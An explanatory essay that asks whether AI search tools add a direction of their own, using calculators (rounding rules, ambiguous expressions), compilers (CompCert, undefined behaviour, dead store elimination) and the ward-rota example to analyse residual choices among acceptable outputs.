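# Is AI search a neutral tool? The comparisons with calculators, compilers and chess engines

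## What does it mean to say that a search tool adds no direction of its own?

A search tool looks through many candidate outputs and returns one or a few that meet an objective its user has set. A route planner, for example, looks through possible routes for the shortest one. In AI search, an AI system does the looking, and the candidates can be anything a computer can represent, including proofs, programs, timetables and paragraphs of text. The term therefore covers much more than looking up web pages. Many recent search tools rely on language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or code on request.

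People often call AI search systems mere tools and compare them with older ones, usually the calculator, the compiler (a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run) and the chess engine (a program that selects chess moves). Each of these makes its user better able to reach a stated goal, and none seems to add any direction of its own. If the same is true of AI search, anyone who dislikes a result should look to the person who set the goal. Otherwise, the tool needs examining too.

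### The claim in its strongest form

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made this claim in a 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He argued that AI algorithms have no will of their own because people program their goals, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to the airport. He acknowledged that, unlike ordinary software, AI has a lot of latitude in how it reaches a goal. But he said the goal stays the same as the algorithm improves, and the algorithm discards candidates that make no progress toward it. People can also check that the result meets the goal and that the machine has kept to its constraints, such as the rules of the road.

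The general principle comes from Steven Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), which defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and concludes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself".

The calculator comparison is usually meant to reassure. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, likened the fear that AI will pursue its own purposes to a fear that a calculator will start making its own calculations. His former colleagues in the University of Washington's computer science department quoted the remark in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (UW CSE, 2014). In a later lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni called AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, "a fancy calculator" applied to a game that is black and white. In *AI is our most powerful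 tool*, Vlad Green (2026) recalled that when calculators replaced slide rules during his years as an engineer, they did the sums while engineers still decided which bridge to build. He wrote that AI likewise contributes capability while people supply the purpose.

Together, these statements mean roughly that the user supplies the goal, the tool searches for a way to achieve it, and the search favours one outcome over another only because of that goal. The claim applies equally to powerful tools. A much more powerful route planner would find better routes, but they would still lead to the airport. The claim also does not depend on who carries out the result. That question was central to Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "tool AI", which would report plans and leave people to act on them.

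A commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* objected to the claim that a search tool adds no direction of its own. The commenter wrote that a general problem solver already has "goals" of a sort, since it is a physical object that does some things and not others. "Goals" is a strong word for this, and Domingos would presumably reject it, but the objection works just as well with "habits". A tool with no will can still have regular habits, so the absence of a will is not enough to establish the claim. The habits must also make no difference to anyone.

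### The older dispute about neutral technology

Philosophers have argued for decades over a broader version of the claim, the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technology is morally neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, observes that people tend to assert the thesis as obvious and seldom argue for it. One of his examples is a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky, that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull.

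The clear exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defended the thesis in 2014. In Heyndels's summary, Pitt argued that artifacts could embody moral values only if someone could identify those values empirically from the artifacts, and that nobody can do so. He concluded that artifacts embody no moral values, whatever their builders intended. The argument depends heavily on Pitt's definition of a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. A hammer cannot endorse anything, so the second premise follows almost from the definition. Heyndels objects that a value is the thing people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, and not the act of endorsing it. He adds that investigators can establish what an artifact's functions are, and can identify its values in the same way.

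Langdon Winner (1980) took the other side in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He objected that talk of tools and their uses leaves out design, which can have consequences before anyone uses the tool. His famous example is about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of the builder Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beach. Other scholars have disputed this history, but Heyndels points out that the strict thesis that artifacts *cannot* embody values would still fail, because even a hypothetical bridge of this kind would refute it.

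Winner's other main example is a mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton but was priced at more than $50,000, an expense only large farms could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner stressed that nobody had alleged a plot. This example is the more instructive of the two for search tools, because it separates a systematic effect from an intended one, but it is also the less conclusive. Winner did not show that another machine could have picked tomatoes as cheaply and kept the small growers in business. Without such an alternative, one could attribute the outcome to the goal of cheap harvesting rather than to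 the machine.

A more recent claim falls between the two camps. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*, quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li saying roughly what the title says, and takes the humans to be those who build and deploy the system. On this reading, the claim allows for a heavily biased tool, as long as the bias came from a person, who need not be the user. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, defines neutrality by whether a technology furthers the goals of its users or those of its manufacturer. The harvester suggests that a tool might also have a bias that neither of them chose.

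We can assess the claim about search tools without deciding whether artifacts embody values. If a scheduling program gives the night shifts to the same nurse every month, anyone can confirm the pattern by counting the shifts. Pitt could agree that the pattern exists and still hold that all the values involved belong to people.

### What the user states and what the user wants

Suppose a ward manager has ten shifts to fill and two nurses, Ana and Ben. She enters the shifts and the nurses' absences into a scheduling program and asks for a rota with one available nurse on every shift. That request is her *stated objective*, the goal as she expressed it. A stated objective can be a formula, a program, a score or, as here, a sentence. Her *intention* is what she wants, including whatever the stated objective leaves out. She also wants the two nurses to share the night shifts fairly, but she did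 not type this because it seemed obvious to her.

Many different rotas put an available nurse on every shift. They make up the *acceptable set*, which is all the outputs that satisfy the stated objective equally well. (If the objective is to maximize a score, the set contains the outputs that tie for the top score, and there may be only one.) The manager needs a single rota, so something has to select one from the set. Her stated objective cannot settle this selection, called the *residual choice*, because all the rotas in the set satisfy it equally well.

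The comparisons with older machines combine two claims. The first is that the tool is neutral toward the stated objective, meaning that it pursues the goal as expressed and never gives it up for a different one. The second is that the tool is neutral toward the intention, meaning that nothing in the way it works pulls the result away from what the user wanted. A program that returns a valid rota that gives Ana every night shift is neutral toward the objective, but the result may well not be what the manager wanted.

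Domingos argues that people set the goals of AI systems and can check the results, but a few pages later he warns that these systems are liable to take instructions too literally and deliver what people asked for instead of what they wanted. His example is a self-driving car told to reach the airport on time at all costs. Green's engineer, who types in the wrong figures and gets a wrong answer from a correct calculation, is in a similar position. Both men treat this as a reason for people to stay in control, and it is one. It also means that the neutrality they defend is toward the objective as stated, which may differ from what the person wanted.

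Users may not want a tool that brings nothing of its own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models pick up the implicit values of the people whose writing they learn from, and that these values guide the models' answers even when the user has not formulated them. The paper counts this as an advantage, because an answer has to be good as well as correct to satisfy a user, and users rarely spell out what "good" involves. If that is right, language models are not neutral in the way a calculator is, and this is part of what makes them useful. A scheduling program with a built-in tendency to share out the night shifts would serve this manager better than one without it. The same tendency would frustrate a manager whose nurses had agreed that Ana would take the night shifts for extra pay.

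### Three conditions for a direction of its own

A tool has a *direction of its own* when its residual choices follow a systematic pattern in a respect that matters to the user or to other people the result affects. Three conditions have to hold together:

- More than one output is acceptable.
- The differences between the acceptable outputs matter to someone.
- The tool's choice among them is systematic.

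If only one valid rota exists, the program has no choice to make. If the valid rotas differ only in typeface, its choice doesn't matter to anyone. If it assigns each open shift at random, Ana may get too many nights in one month, but the nights will come out roughly even over a year. None of the conditions requires the program to want anything.

Assigning one of two nurses to each of ten shifts gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, candidate rotas. If Ana is away for two of the shifts and Ben for another two, those four shifts can each go to only one nurse. The other six remain open, which leaves 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, acceptable rotas. One *bit* of selection cuts a set of candidates in half. Going from 1,024 candidates to 64 takes four halvings, so the manager's objective supplies 4 bits. Going from 64 to the single rota on the noticeboard takes six more, so the program supplies 6 bits. In general,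 with *N* candidates and *A* acceptable ones, the objective supplies log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*A*) bits and the tool supplies the remaining log<sub>2</sub>(*A*).

So the program does more of the selecting than the manager does, but how much that matters depends on the shifts. If the six open shifts are all weekday mornings and the nurses like mornings equally well, the 6 bits make no difference to anyone. If they are weekend nights and the program assigns the first available nurse in alphabetical order, Ana gets all six every month. Alphabetical order was a convenient way to break ties, and no programmer meant to disadvantage her. If five of the shifts are mornings and the sixth is Christmas night, the single bit that determines who works Christmas covers nearly everything the nurses care about.

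A bit count measures how much the program selects, not how much those choices matter. It also depends on what is counted as a candidate. If the program also picks one of 16 colour schemes for the printed rota, the acceptable set grows from 64 to 1,024 and the program's share rises from 6 bits to 10, though nobody's working month changes. The count doesn't reflect the third condition either, since the coin-tossing program and the alphabetical one both settle 6 bits.

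Those two programs can be told apart by their rotas over several months. Only one of the 64 acceptable rotas gives Ana all six open shifts, so a program that chose evenly among them would pick that one about one month in 64, and three months running about once in 262,000 tries. A few months of rotas are therefore enough to reveal the alphabetical rule. Some imbalances do come from the objective. If Ben had been the one away for all four fixed shifts, every valid rota would have given those four to Ana.

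### The swap test

We can look for a direction without knowing how the tool works. In the *swap test*, we replace the tool with another that meets the same stated objective and see whether anything that matters changes. If the hospital swaps in a scheduling program that reads the staff list from the bottom, Ben works the six nights. Both programs fully satisfy the manager's objective, but two people's lives go differently depending on which one the hospital bought.

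Winner reported a similar real comparison. The historian David Noble studied two systems for automating machine tools, record/playback and numerical control, which had similar basic electronic and mechanical components. He found that the choice between them had crucial consequences for the balance of power between managers and workers on the shop floor. Someone who looked only at cost and efficiency would have missed those consequences.

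A single swap proves little, because swapping in a coin-tossing program will also change this month's rota. The tester has to repeat the swap over many requests and look for a difference that persists. A lasting difference shows that at least one of the two tools has a direction, but not which one. Finding no difference is easier to misread. Replacing one alphabetical program with another changes nothing, because both favour the same names. Passing the test is a reason for some trust only if the substitutes came from people who made their decisions independently.

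Domingos's safeguard also fails here. People can check that the machine's output meets their objective, but all 64 rotas would pass, including the one that gives Ana every open night.

### Three features of the older machines

Calculators, compilers and chess engines all have a reputation for neutrality, but each illustrates a different reason for it.

A calculation such as seven times eight has a *unique correct output*, so the acceptable set has one member and the residual choice is zero bits. The first of the three conditions therefore fails, and the other two don't matter.

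A compiler can choose among many sequences of machine instructions that carry out the same program. A program's semantics, or meaning, is the set of behaviours that the programming language's definition allows it to have. Compilers offer *semantics preservation*, a guarantee that the translated program behaves only in those ways. This guarantee is relevant to the second condition because the compiler may choose freely, provided its choices don't change what the program is allowed to do. Some people now describe language models as compilers for plain English, which would mean that the same guarantee applied to everyday requests.

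A chess engine has a *crisp objective*, meaning one that determines whether, or how well, every candidate output succeeds. The rules of chess define what counts as a win, and Etzioni's phrase about a black-and-white game points to the same property in Go. Of the three features, this one does the least to prevent a tool from adding a direction of its own, because it specifies exactly which outputs are acceptable without reducing their number. The ward manager's objective was also crisp. Anyone with the list of absences could have sorted the 1,024 rotas into valid and invalid with no doubtful cases, but 64 would still have been valid.

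## Why does a calculator leave nothing to choose?

Seven times eight has one correct answer, and a calculator can display it in full. Two divided by three is 0.6666…, with sixes that never end, and a calculator has room for only so many digits. It has to return a number close to the exact answer, and there is more than one such number. A calculator therefore leaves nothing to choose only if someone has already fixed what the expression means and how to round the result.

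### One rule for rounding

For decades, computer makers chose their own rounding rules. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) write in *Floating-point arithmetic* that machines from the 1950s to the 1970s differed in number base, precision and rounding, and that on some early ones a result only had to be roughly right. A program could check that a number was not zero, divide by it, and still stop with a division-by-zero error. To make software work on several machines, programmers sometimes inserted multiplications by 1, or added 0.5 twice instead of adding 1.

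The IEEE 754 standard, which an engineering association adopted in 1985, ended this. It covers floating-point numbers, which computers store as a fixed number of digits plus an exponent that places the point, much like scientific notation. Its central idea is *correct rounding*, which it requires for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. The machine must return the number it would get by working out the exact answer, with infinitely many digits if necessary, and then rounding once.

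A machine that keeps three significant digits can't represent 2 ÷ 3 exactly, only its neighbours 0.666 and 0.667. If it could return either, the acceptable set would have two members and the machine would supply one bit of selection. Requiring it to round to the nearest neighbour leaves only 0.667. But 1.25 × 1.30 is exactly 1.625, halfway between 1.62 and 1.63, so the standard also needs a rule for ties. Its default is to take the neighbour whose last digit is even, in this case 1.62.

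Any two machines that follow the standard must agree on basic arithmetic, even if their circuits have nothing in common, because the exact answer is a single number and the rounding rule assigns one output to every number. They therefore pass the swap test by definition, whether or not their design teams worked independently. Many pocket calculators use their own decimal arithmetic instead of the standard's formats, but the same reasoning applies to any machine whose rounding rule is fixed and known.

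The guarantee covers single operations, but not every task built from them. On the three-digit machine, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the user adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Every step in both calculations is correct. Boldo and colleagues point out that a computer that splits a long sum among several processor cores may get a different total depending on how many cores are free. So "Add up these numbers" has more than one acceptable output until someone fixes the order, which a person with a pocket calculator does by pressing the keys.

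### What a different rounding rule changes

The standard has several rounding rules, and they give different answers on the three-digit machine:

| Rounding rule | 2 ÷ 3 | −2 ÷ 3 | 1.25 × 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest, ties to even (default) | 0.667 | −0.667 | 1.62 |
| To nearest, ties away from zero | 0.667 | −0.667 | 1.63 |
| Upward | 0.667 | −0.666 | 1.63 |
| Downward | 0.666 | −0.667 | 1.62 |
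| Toward zero | 0.666 | −0.666 | 1.62 |

Each rounding rule has its uses. Rounding a result once downward and once upward gives two numbers with the exact answer between them, which helps when an engineer needs a guaranteed limit. Accountants use the rule that rounds ties away from zero.

These small differences add up. Suppose a bank owes interest to 1,000 savers and every amount ends in exactly half a penny. Rounding ties away from zero costs the bank an extra £5, and rounding toward zero costs the savers £5. With ties to even, about half the amounts go up and half go down, provided odd and even pennies are equally common, so the total hardly changes. Boldo and colleagues give this lack of bias as one reason for the default.

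If the bank's machine applied one of the lopsided rules that nobody had asked for, it would have a bias of its own, towards either the savers or the bank. When the user specifies the rule, it becomes part of the stated objective, and the machine has no choice left to make. Most users never change the setting, so they get the rule that a standards committee chose.

A machine can also avoid bias without always giving the same output. In *stochastic rounding*, it picks between the two neighbours at random, with the nearer one more likely. It would round 2 ÷ 3 to 0.667 two times out of three and to 0.666 otherwise, which averages to exactly two thirds. Boldo and colleagues note that this gives better error bounds in long sums but makes calculations hard to reproduce.

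### The table-maker's dilemma

Correct rounding is much harder to guarantee for functions such as sine and the logarithm than for division. In division, the remainder determines which way to round. Dividing 2,000 by 3 gives 666 with 2 left over, and since 2 is more than half of 3, the machine rounds up. Calculating a sine leaves no remainder, so a machine can only calculate an approximation and a limit on how far off it might be.

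Suppose the three-digit machine calculates a sine as 0.6235, give or take 0.0001. If the exact value is 0.6234, the correct output is 0.623, and if it is 0.6236, the correct output is 0.624. The machine can calculate more digits, but it may get 0.623500, give or take 0.000001, which still doesn't determine the correct output. This is the *table-maker's dilemma*, named after the people who compiled printed tables of such functions. As *The table maker's quantum search* (2026) explains, nobody knows beforehand how much precision a correct rounding will need.

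The common 64-bit format holds 53 binary digits. Boldo and colleagues give an extreme example of a number whose natural logarithm has 65 zeros in a row immediately after those 53 digits. A machine rounding upward has to calculate past all the zeros to determine whether a nonzero digit follows.

Abraham Ziv proposed a practical method for rounding correctly in 1991. The machine first calculates quickly and checks whether every value within its margin of error would round to the same number. If so, it returns that number, and otherwise it recalculates with more precision. Anderson, Cornea and colleagues (2026), in *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications*, note that early versions could be extremely slow for some inputs. Other researchers later found the hardest inputs to round for many functions. The hardest case for a function determines how much precision is always enough, so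 the machine no longer has to recalculate an unknown number of times.

Because of the dilemma, the standard has only recommended correct rounding for these functions, so two computers can both comply with it and give different last digits for the same sine. *RLIBM-PROG* (2021) reported that the mainstream software libraries that compute these functions still didn't round correctly for every input, even in the smaller 32-bit format. In the 64-bit format, the last digit is roughly the sixteenth significant decimal digit, so the difference rarely matters except to people who need identical results on different machines.

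The gap is closing. In 2023 Boldo and colleagues wrote that the hardest cases for sine in the 64-bit format were not yet known over its whole range. By July 2026, Brisebarre, Lauter and colleagues' web page *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* listed them as known for sine, cosine and tangent. Brisebarre, Hanrot and colleagues (2026), in *Correctly-rounded evaluation of a function*, argue that a future standard should require correctly rounded versions of a core set of functions. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Ziv*, expect the next standard, due around 2029, to do so. Leaving no choice in the results takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues count 161,000 lines of code for 193 functions in CORE-MATH, one of the leading libraries.

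### Who decides what the expression means?

A calculator applies rounding rules only once it has an expression with a definite meaning. Calculators have given two different answers to 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2), and neither was caused by a malfunction.

Texas Instruments' *Calculators, Chaos and the Sheriff of Order* documents that the company's own models give different answers to 6 ÷ 2(2 + 1). The TI-82 works out 2(2 + 1) first, then divides 6 by 6 to get 1. The TI-83 and later models divide 6 by 2 first, then multiply by 3 to get 9. The models differ in how they treat *implied multiplication*, where the user leaves out the multiplication sign. If the user types the sign, they all return 9.

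People who write 1/2X on paper usually mean 1 divided by 2X. Texas Instruments' *Implied Multiplication Versus Explicit Multiplication on TI Graphing Calculators* says the company's older calculators gave implied multiplication priority so that users could type expressions as they would write them. The company dropped this priority from the TI-83 onward. Unlike the TI-83, Casio's calculator inserts the missing parentheses, according to *Basic Input Rules*. It turns 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) into 6 ÷ (2(1 + 2)), so the answer is 1.

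According to Casio's *Calculation Priority Sequence*, one setting determines whether a particular key enters a number in scientific notation or an ordinary power of ten, so the same keystrokes for 100 ÷ 2 × 10² can give either 0.5 or 5,000. Many simple calculators also carry out operations in the order the user presses the keys, so 1 + 2 × 3 comes to 9 instead of 7.

*The PEMDAS Paradox* (Linkletter, 2019) argues that 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) is not well defined, so neither 1 nor 9 is a wrong answer. Schools around the world teach two incompatible conventions, and calculator makers have had to pick one. Linkletter suggests that "syntax error" would arguably be the best response, which would return the decision to the user. He also notes that the online answer engine Wolfram Alpha reads 6 ÷ 2x as 3x, but departs from its usual treatment of implied multiplication when it reads sin 3x as the sine of 3x,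 to match what people obviously mean.

So a calculator can have a direction of its own when the user types an ambiguous expression. The acceptable set contains both 1 and 9, the difference may well matter, and a given model always returns the same one. This is an exception to the calculator's neutrality, but a small one. The manufacturers publish their rules, and Texas Instruments' *Implied Multiplication* warns users that other calculators may read 1/2X differently. Most importantly, the user can remove the choice by adding one pair of parentheses.

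### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some pairs of numbers incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. The processor used a built-in table to divide, and some of the table's values were missing. *Byte* magazine estimated that about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would be inaccurate. Most users were unlikely to notice, but Intel's handling of the flaw drew heavy criticism, and the company announced a recall that December.

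The Pentium bug was an *error* because the processor's output fell outside the set of acceptable answers, whereas a direction shows in which acceptable answers a tool chooses. Both can be systematic, and the Pentium's table produced the same wrong quotient every time someone divided the same two numbers. An error can even favour someone. For example, lenders would gain if a faulty chip always added a penny to the interest on a loan.

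The faults in the Pentium and the alphabetical scheduling program differ in how people find and correct them. One wrong quotient was enough to show that the Pentium was faulty, and anyone with a pencil could confirm it without asking what Intel or its customers preferred. A repaired chip had to return the correct quotient. No single rota could show in the same way that the scheduling program was faulty. To correct it, someone has to decide what a fair rota would be, and people may disagree about that.

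When a calculator gives 0.667 for 2 ÷ 3, the output is exactly what the rule requires, so it isn't an error in this sense either. Mathematicians use the term "rounding error" for the gap between 0.667 and two thirds.

### What is left to the user

An unambiguous expression and a fixed rounding rule allow only one output, so a calculator is neutral toward the stated objective and cannot pull the result away from the user's intention. If the result isn't what the user intended, the mismatch arose when the user chose the sum. The same would be true of any search tool whose user could prove that a specification allows only one output.

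The ward manager could use a calculator to share out the six open nights. Dividing by two gives Ana and Ben three nights each. If Ana works twice as many hours as Ben, the manager might prefer to share the nights in proportion to hours, which gives Ana four and Ben two. The calculator gets both calculations right. How many nights Ana works depends on which calculation the manager chooses, and on whether she sticks to the answer when Ben asks for Christmas off.

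## What does a compiler preserve, and what does it decide?

Almost every program has many correct translations, so a compiler can't be neutral for the reason a calculator is. To multiply a number by 15, for example, a processor can use its multiplication instruction, or it can shift the number four binary places to the left, which multiplies it by 16, and then subtract the original number. Both methods give the same result, and the compiler has to pick one. A large program involves a great many such choices, so a compiler supplies far more bits of selection than the ward manager's scheduling program did.

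Programmers rarely worry about these choices because they expect every translation to do the same thing when it runs. Semantics preservation guarantees this, but the value of the guarantee depends on what counts as "the same thing".

### The theorem behind CompCert

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, and its developers built it for software on which lives depend. It comes with a mathematical proof that it translates correctly, and a computer has checked the proof. Xavier Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, first considers a strict definition of correctness, under which the source program and the compiled code have exactly the same observable behaviours. He rejects it as too strong to use. C lets some programs behave in more than one way, and a compiler may settle on one of them. His relaxed definition is:

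If no possible run of the source program *S* goes wrong, every observable behaviour of the compiled code *C* is one that *S* allows.

A run "goes wrong" when it reaches an operation to which the language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Writing *S* ⇓ *B* for "program *S* can run with behaviour *B*", the definition becomes:

*S* safe ⇒ for every *B*, (*C* ⇓ *B* ⇒ *S* ⇓ *B*)

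The compiled code can behave only in ways the source allowed, but it may keep only some of those behaviors.

Leroy's manual, *The CompCert C verified compiler* (2020), describes two further freedoms the compiler has. It may refuse to translate a program, and it may remove a failure. For instance, if a program would crash on a division by zero whose result it never uses, the compiler can delete the division so that the program runs to the end.

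By the theorem, if an engineer proves that a source program never sends a motor a speed above some limit, the compiled code never will either. The same goes for any other property of observable behaviour, so the engineer doesn't have to study the compiler's choices one by one.

CompCert's *Context and motivations* counts as observable whether the program finishes, whether it ends normally or with an error, and every call to a standard library function for input or output. It also counts every read or write of a variable that the programmer has marked *volatile*, a C keyword often used for memory that a hardware device shares with the program. It explicitly excludes execution time and memory consumption. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) points out that language standards often leave power consumption unspecified as well, and that correctness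 proofs ignore the data that a finished function leaves behind in memory.

Those omissions can affect security. D'Silva and colleagues describe an encryption function with two branches. The programmer wrote both to do the same amount of arithmetic. One branch calculates 2 × 15 + 3. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to make them more efficient, calculates this in advance and replaces it with 33. The function still returns the right values, but that branch is now faster, and an attacker who can time the function may learn something about the secret key.

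### When the compiler picks the behaviour

Some of the compiler's choices are observable. Take this program:

```c
int a() { printf("A"); return 1; }
int b() { printf("B"); return 2; }

int main() {
    printf("%d\n", a() + b());
    return 0;
}
```

A C program prints the value of `a() + b()`. The function `a` prints A and returns 1, and `b` prints B and returns 2. The sum is always 3, but C doesn't fix which function runs first, so the program may correctly print either AB3 or BA3. The compiler chooses between these two outputs, which amounts to one bit of information. The CompCert manual has a version with three functions, whose calls can run in six orders. The sum is always 6, and the compiler's choice of order amounts to log<sub>2</sub>(6), or about 2.6 bits.

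Real compilers differ on this. In the forum thread *C Evaluation*, toml_12953 (2022) reported compiling a similar program with two compilers. The two compiled versions printed the messages in opposite orders, then printed the same product. The poster asked which was right, and another member answered that both were.

The order of two printed letters seldom matters, but evaluation order can also change a numerical result. In another of the manual's examples, a variable `x` starts at 0, and a function `f` adds 1 to `x` and returns the new value. The program then calculates `f() - x`. If `f` runs first, `x` has become 1 and the answer is 1 − 1 = 0. If the program reads `x` first, the answer is 1 − 0 = 1. C allows both orders, so the compiler's choice determines the answer. A compiler that always evaluates from left to right will always give 0.

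This resembles the calculator's two readings of 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2), and the user can again remove the choice, but not with parentheses. Writing `a() + (b() + c())` specifies which numbers to add first, but the compiler can still make the calls in any of six orders. To fix the order, the programmer has to put the calls in separate statements, which C executes in sequence.

### Undefined behaviour and the vanishing check

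The order of the calls in `a() + b()` is an example of *unspecified behaviour*. Krebbers, Leroy and Wiedijk (2014) explain that the C standard uses this term where it allows two or more behaviours and the compiler may choose differently each time. If the compiler's makers have to document their choice, the behaviour is *implementation-defined*. The standard imposes no requirements at all on *undefined behaviour*.

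Gallium's blog post *Non-determinism and sequence points in C* (2013) shows how much unspecified and undefined behaviour differ. Its program calculates `(x = 3) + (x = 4)` and then prints `x`. C forbids a program to change the same variable twice within an expression like this, so the behaviour is undefined. If only the order of evaluation were unspecified, the sum would be 7 and `x` would be either 3 or 4. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, produced 8 and 4, because it made both assignments first and then added `x` to itself.

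According to D'Silva and colleagues, language designers leave behaviour undefined to accommodate differences between kinds of hardware and to let compilers produce faster code. Compilers produce that faster code by translating each program as if undefined behaviour never occurred in it.

This can remove a safety check. *Silent Bugs Matter*, a 2023 study by Xu, Lu and colleagues of security bugs that compilers introduce, gives the example of a programmer who wants to know whether adding 10 to a whole number `x` would exceed the largest value `x` can hold. On a typical machine that value is 2,147,483,647, and adding 10 to it wraps round to −2,147,483,639. The programmer therefore writes `if (x + 10 < x)`, followed by code that handles the problem.

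In C, however, exceeding the limit with an ordinary signed integer is undefined behaviour. That leaves the optimizer with two cases:

- If the sum stays within the limit, `x + 10` is greater than `x`, so the condition is false and the check does nothing.
- If the sum exceeds the limit, the standard permits any behaviour, including skipping the check.

The optimizer may delete the check because deleting it is allowed in both cases. If it does, the program loses its protection in the very situation the programmer wrote the check for.

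CompCert's makers chose instead to define the result of such an overflow as the wrapped-round number, so the check keeps its meaning. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover programs with the undefined behaviour that remains, such as reading outside an array. Programmers can't always find out whether the guarantee applies because, as Besson, Blazy and Wilke note, no general method can determine for every C program whether it is free of undefined behaviour. Analysis tools can establish this for many individual programs, so developers of critical software use them alongside CompCert.

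### Errors and sabotage

A compiler can also be wrong. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for such errors with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to *Paper Reading* (2022), a set of notes on their paper, a script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs.

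This is a swap test, but the testers designed it to find errors. Csmith generates programs that avoid unspecified and undefined behaviour, so each program has only one correct output. If a program's output differs between two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. If Csmith had included programs like `a() + b()`, the testers would have had to separate real errors from legitimate differences.

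Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and, worse, silently produced wrong code for others. They also found bugs in CompCert, but the CompCert manual quotes their finding that it had none of the bugs in the optimizing stages that they had found in all the other compilers. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which their testing tool, Csmith, could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

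That is strong evidence for the value of the proof, although the proof doesn't cover the whole path from source to processor. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct, including all the optimizations, but other programs prepare the source text and do the final assembly. The code CompCert generates also runs roughly 10% slower than code from GCC at its first level of optimization.

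Sabotage in a compiler is harder to find than an accidental bug. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it translates the program that handles logins. A second alteration makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code, and the sabotage will persist in later versions without appearing in any source code. Like the bugs Csmith found, this violates semantics preservation, because the login program does something its source doesn't allow. But a random test would expose the sabotage only if it tried the secret password on the login program. A proof about a compiler's source code isn't enough either, because some other compiler has to translate that source. Thompson concluded that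 people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves.

### A correct compiler that leaves the key behind

Suppose that nobody has tampered with the compiler, that it contains no errors, and that the source program has no undefined behaviour. The compiled program can still be less secure than its source. The best-known case involves code of this kind:

```c
void encrypt_message() {
    int key = read_key();
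    use(key);
    key = 0;    // erase the key
}
```

The programmer overwrites the key so that nobody can find it in memory later. An optimizing compiler may remove that line, in the following steps:

1. The optimizer examines each *store*, meaning each instruction that assigns a value to a variable.
2. It follows every path the program could take from there and looks for an instruction that reads the assigned value.
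3. After `key = 0` it finds none, because the function ends and `key` exists only inside it. The store is *dead*.
4. The optimizer deletes the store, which makes the program slightly shorter and faster.
5. When the function ends, the processor marks its stretch of memory as free but doesn't erase it. The key stays there until something else happens to overwrite it.

An attacker who exploits a weakness elsewhere in the program to read its memory may then find the key. D'Silva and colleagues note that GCC performs this *dead store elimination* by default whenever optimization is on, and that researchers have formally proved the technique correct in more than one way. The proofs are sound, but they cover only observable behaviour, and the program produces the same output with or without the line. The absence of the key from memory isn't observable behaviour in this sense, so the proofs don't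 guarantee that compilation preserves it.

The compiler meets all three conditions for having a direction of its own. Keeping the store and deleting it are both acceptable, the difference matters to anyone whose messages the key protects, and the compiler deletes dead stores systematically. It favors speed over whatever the language definition leaves out. Programmers ask for speed when they turn on optimization, so they share responsibility for that direction. But the programmer who wrote `key = 0` plainly didn't want the key left in memory to make the program faster.

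### Why a checker can't simply catch the leak

Deng and Namjoshi's *Securing A Compiler Transformation* found that it is much harder to check whether the deletion exposes a secret than to check whether it is correct. The security check would be done by a second program that runs after the compiler and compares the two versions.

A checker verifies that a dead store elimination is *correct* by confirming that the two versions of the program differ only in the deleted stores, then repeating the analysis that identified those stores as dead. This takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's length.

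Deng and Namjoshi define a program as leaking if two runs with the same public input but different secrets produce different outputs, or if both runs finish and leave different values in memory. A deletion is secure if it adds no new leaks. They show that no checker can decide this for every program.

Their argument starts with any program *R* that has no inputs or outputs and adds two steps after it. The first copies a secret into an ordinary variable, and the second overwrites the copy. An optimizer deletes the overwrite because nothing reads the variable afterwards. If *R* finishes, the shortened program copies the secret and leaves it in memory, so the deletion creates a leak. If *R* runs forever, the program never reaches the copy step and nothing leaks. A checker that could always determine whether the deletion creates a leak could therefore also determine whether *R* ever finishes.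 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

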